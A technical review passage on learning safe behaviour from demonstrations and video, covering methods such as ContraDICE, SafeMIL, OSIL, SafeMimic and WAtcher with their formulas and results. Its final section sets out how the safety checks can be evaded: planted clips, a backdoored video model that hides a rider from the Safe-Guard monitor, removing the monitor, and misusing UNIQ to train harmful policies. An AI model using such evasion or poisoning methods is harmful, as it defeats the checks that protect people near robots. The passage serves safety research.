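UNIQ had the lowest cost on every task, partly because it did less. With the car and buttons, its cost was 66 per cent lower than plain cloning's, but its return was 76 per cent lower, so it incurred more cost per unit of return. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the unwanted actions left few rewarding ones on the button tasks.

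### Adding good examples

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, give the learner some expert demonstrations as well. Their method, ContraDICE, minimises

D(policy ‖ good) − α D(policy ‖ bad)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between distributions of state–action pairs, and α sets how strongly the bad examples repel the policy. If α is less than 1, the good examples attract the policy more strongly than the bad ones repel it, and the objective is convex, which makes it much easier to minimise.

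For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to (good / bad^α)^(1/(1−α)). Suppose the good drivers stop 60 per cent of the time and roll 40 per cent, while the bad drivers stop 20 per cent and roll 80 per cent. If α is 0.5, stopping gets a weight of 0.6² / 0.2, or 1.8, and rolling gets 0.4² / 0.8, or 0.2. The policy then rolls 10 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent if it copied only the good drivers. The bad examples can therefore correct faults that remain in the good ones.

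Across 18 datasets of simulated walking and object handling, ContraDICE averaged 94.1 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. SafeDICE averaged 19.5, and ContraDICE without the bad demonstrations averaged 78.8. However, the bad demonstrations were mostly just unskilled. On the walking tasks, they came from random or half-trained policies, which are easy to tell from an expert. Unwanted behaviour by a skilled demonstrator, such as a driver rolling through a stop sign, looks much more like good behaviour.

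### SafeMIL and OSIL: inferring which moments are risky

A reviewer can often see that a recording contains something unsafe without being able to put a cost on each moment. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, infer those costs from labels on whole recordings. They draw groups, called bags, of K recordings and train a cost function c so that bags of unwanted recordings score higher than unlabelled bags:

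score = (1/K) Σ over recordings Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)

The discount γ is slightly below 1. Bags help because a single unlabelled recording may be unsafe. If 10 per cent of the unlabelled recordings are safe, a bag of 8 chosen at random contains at least one safe recording 57 per cent of the time, and a bag of 128, the size used in the experiments, almost always does.

The policy then clones the unlabelled recordings, each weighted by exp(−estimated cost / β). When β is 0.5, a recording with a cost of 0.5 counts about 20 times as much as one with a cost of 2.

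The table shows each policy's cost minus that of a reference policy trained with the true costs and rewards, so lower is better. Every method except the reference and plain cloning used 50 unwanted recordings, and all learned from the same 200 unlabelled recordings.

| Task | Cloning | Best of three other methods | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker with speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer with speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
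| Ant with speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circling | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Moving to goals | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was the safest method on four tasks but was clearly beaten on circling. It kept at least 87 per cent of the reference policy's return on every task, so its safety gains did not come from abandoning the tasks. However, the test data made the problem easier than it would be in practice, because the unsafe recordings came from the least safe quarter of the source data and the safe ones from the safest quarter, with none from the middle half.

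Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, allow for recordings with intermediate costs. OSIL also learns a cost by comparing unwanted recordings with unlabelled ones, but uses it to judge the policy's own choices:

L = −E[log π(a | s)] + λ E[Q_cost(s, π(s))]

The cloning term keeps the policy close to the recordings, while Q_cost estimates the total future cost of the policy's action. The weight λ rises when the policy's actions have a higher estimated cost than the recorded ones. Across six tasks, OSIL improved on the safest competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8. On the circling task, its performance declined gradually as the researchers reduced the number of unwanted recordings from 50 to 5. OSIL also relies on most of the unlabelled recordings showing the task done well.

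### If there were only video

All four methods need recorded actions because they estimate frequencies or costs for state–action pairs and train the policy at least partly by cloning. None of the papers tests a version for plain video.

SafeMIL's cost function would probably be the easiest to adapt, since its labels apply to whole recordings. It could learn a cost c(s, s′) for pairs of frames, much as GAIfO learns a reward. Such pairs would show a car rolling past a stop line, but might not show someone secretly copying a customer's records with a keyboard shortcut.

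The cost could then show which clips to favour, but cloning those clips would still require pseudo-labels or latent actions. Labellers such as VideoAgentTrek's miss most keyboard shortcuts, so a method that relies on their labels cannot penalise the shortcuts they miss.

OSIL would need a bigger change because it has to evaluate actions that nobody in the footage took. If it had a cost only for frames, it would need a world model to predict the result of each action, and training that model would require some recorded actions. The embodiment gap would also make costs learned from videos of people less reliable for robots.

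### SafeMimic: checking a copied movement

A check on the trained policy can stop an unsafe action whatever its cause. Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMimic*, built such a check into a robot that copies a household task from one video of a person. The robot tracks the person's movements and considers small variations on them. Several networks estimate the probability that each variation will cause a particular kind of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a lost grip:

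Q_safe = max(Q₁, Q₂, …, Q_K)

The networks learn in simulation, where failures do no damage. The robot carries out the variation with the lowest Q_safe. If every variation exceeds a limit, the robot reverses its last movement and tries another route, and eventually another grip.

In tests on seven tasks, 13.4 per cent of the robot's actions were unsafe when it copied the person directly, 14.2 per cent when it explored variations without the safety check, and 0.6 per cent when it used SafeMimic. Direct copying never completed a whole task, while SafeMimic completed each one in at least two of five attempts. If unsafe actions occur independently, a 0.6 per cent rate still gives a 45 per cent chance of at least one unsafe action in 100.

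SafeMimic covers only the failures that Bahety and colleagues listed in advance. Leaving the fridge door open is not one of them, so the networks would probably not predict a failure if the person in the video did this.

### SafeCasa and WAtcher: spotting danger in successful runs

SafeCasa shows how often runs counted as successes can include careless handling. The robot completed the task in 399 of the 520 runs with clear labels, and 41 of those 399 included a drop or collision. Kim and colleagues did not trace these faults to the demonstrations.

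In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such events. Their robot policy proposes 16 commands at a time, and its video model predicts the result. A small network called Safe-Guard then uses the current view, the robot's position, the commands and the predicted frames to score the risk. If the risk is too high, the robot retreats a short distance and the policy proposes different commands.

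To train Safe-Guard, the researchers altered expert movements, carried them out in simulation and on a real robot, and recorded what happened. This produced 25,434 labelled examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous.

In 400 simulated trials, Safe-Guard reduced the share with a hazard from 27.0 to 10.8 per cent. Without the predicted frames, the share fell only to 16.8 per cent, so the predictions helped. On four tasks that were not in its training data, the share fell from 29.8 to 17.3 per cent. In staged tests on a real robot, hazards fell from 43 to 6 in 60 runs.

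In simulation, Safe-Guard caught 82.0 per cent of hazardous proposals and wrongly rejected 5.3 per cent of safe ones. If hazards are rare, most alarms could be false even at this fairly low false-alarm rate. If 10 of 1,000 proposals were hazardous, Safe-Guard would raise about 8 correct alarms and 52 false ones. The false alarms do not seem to disrupt tasks much, because a retreat is short. On five ordinary real-robot tasks, success was 74.0 per cent with Safe-Guard and 75.5 per cent without it.

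### Whether reinforcement learning removes copied faults

Later reinforcement learning could remove a copied fault, leave it alone or make it worse, depending on the reward. Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from its pretrained behaviour, as OpenAI did in Minecraft. For one common form of this penalty, the best policy for a single decision is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(R(a) / β)

where π₀ is the pretrained policy, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a cloned policy rolls through a stop sign 90 per cent of the time and β is 0.1.

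| Reward for rolling, minus reward for stopping | Rolls after training (%) |
|---|---|
| +0.1, because it saves time | 96 |
| 0 | 90 |
| −0.1 | 77 |
| −0.5 | 6 |

A reward that does not account for the rule leaves the habit unchanged, and a small penalty has little effect. If β were 0.5, the policy would still roll 77 per cent of the time even with a penalty of 0.5.

Rewarding success alone would probably discourage some faults and reinforce others. In SafeCasa, 42 of the 83 unsafe runs failed, but the other 41 succeeded and would have earned the full reward. Kim and colleagues plan to use a vision-language model as a safety reward instead. The policy could then learn unsafe behaviour that the model fails to detect.

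OSIL offers some indirect evidence that a learned cost can outweigh the incentive to imitate. It produced safer policies than cloning even though its loss still rewards copying the unsafe recordings. But OSIL learns from a fixed dataset, and none of these experiments tracked what happens to a fault copied from video during later reinforcement learning.

### What still gets through

Each safeguard depends on someone having recognised the problem. If reviewers regard rolling stops as normal, they will not filter them out or mark them as unwanted. A check like WAtcher's, trained on collisions and falls, would also allow a rolling stop at an empty junction, because it causes no collision.

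Planted clips can also get past a filter or check trained without examples of the attacker's cue. WAtcher has a further weakness because Safe-Guard relies partly on the policy's own video model. If an attacker had trained that model to make a yellow rider vanish, as in BadDreamer, the predicted frames would show a clear road. Safe-Guard would still have the current view, but replacing its predicted frames with unrelated ones lowered its accuracy by 10.9 percentage points. A separate world model would be less exposed to this attack, and in Shan and colleagues' comparison, using one reduced accuracy only from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent.

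A trainer who wants a harmful policy can leave out Safe-Guard, because it is a separate module. Such a trainer could also use UNIQ to push the policy away from safe demonstrations by marking them as unwanted. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse their method to teach harmful behaviour.
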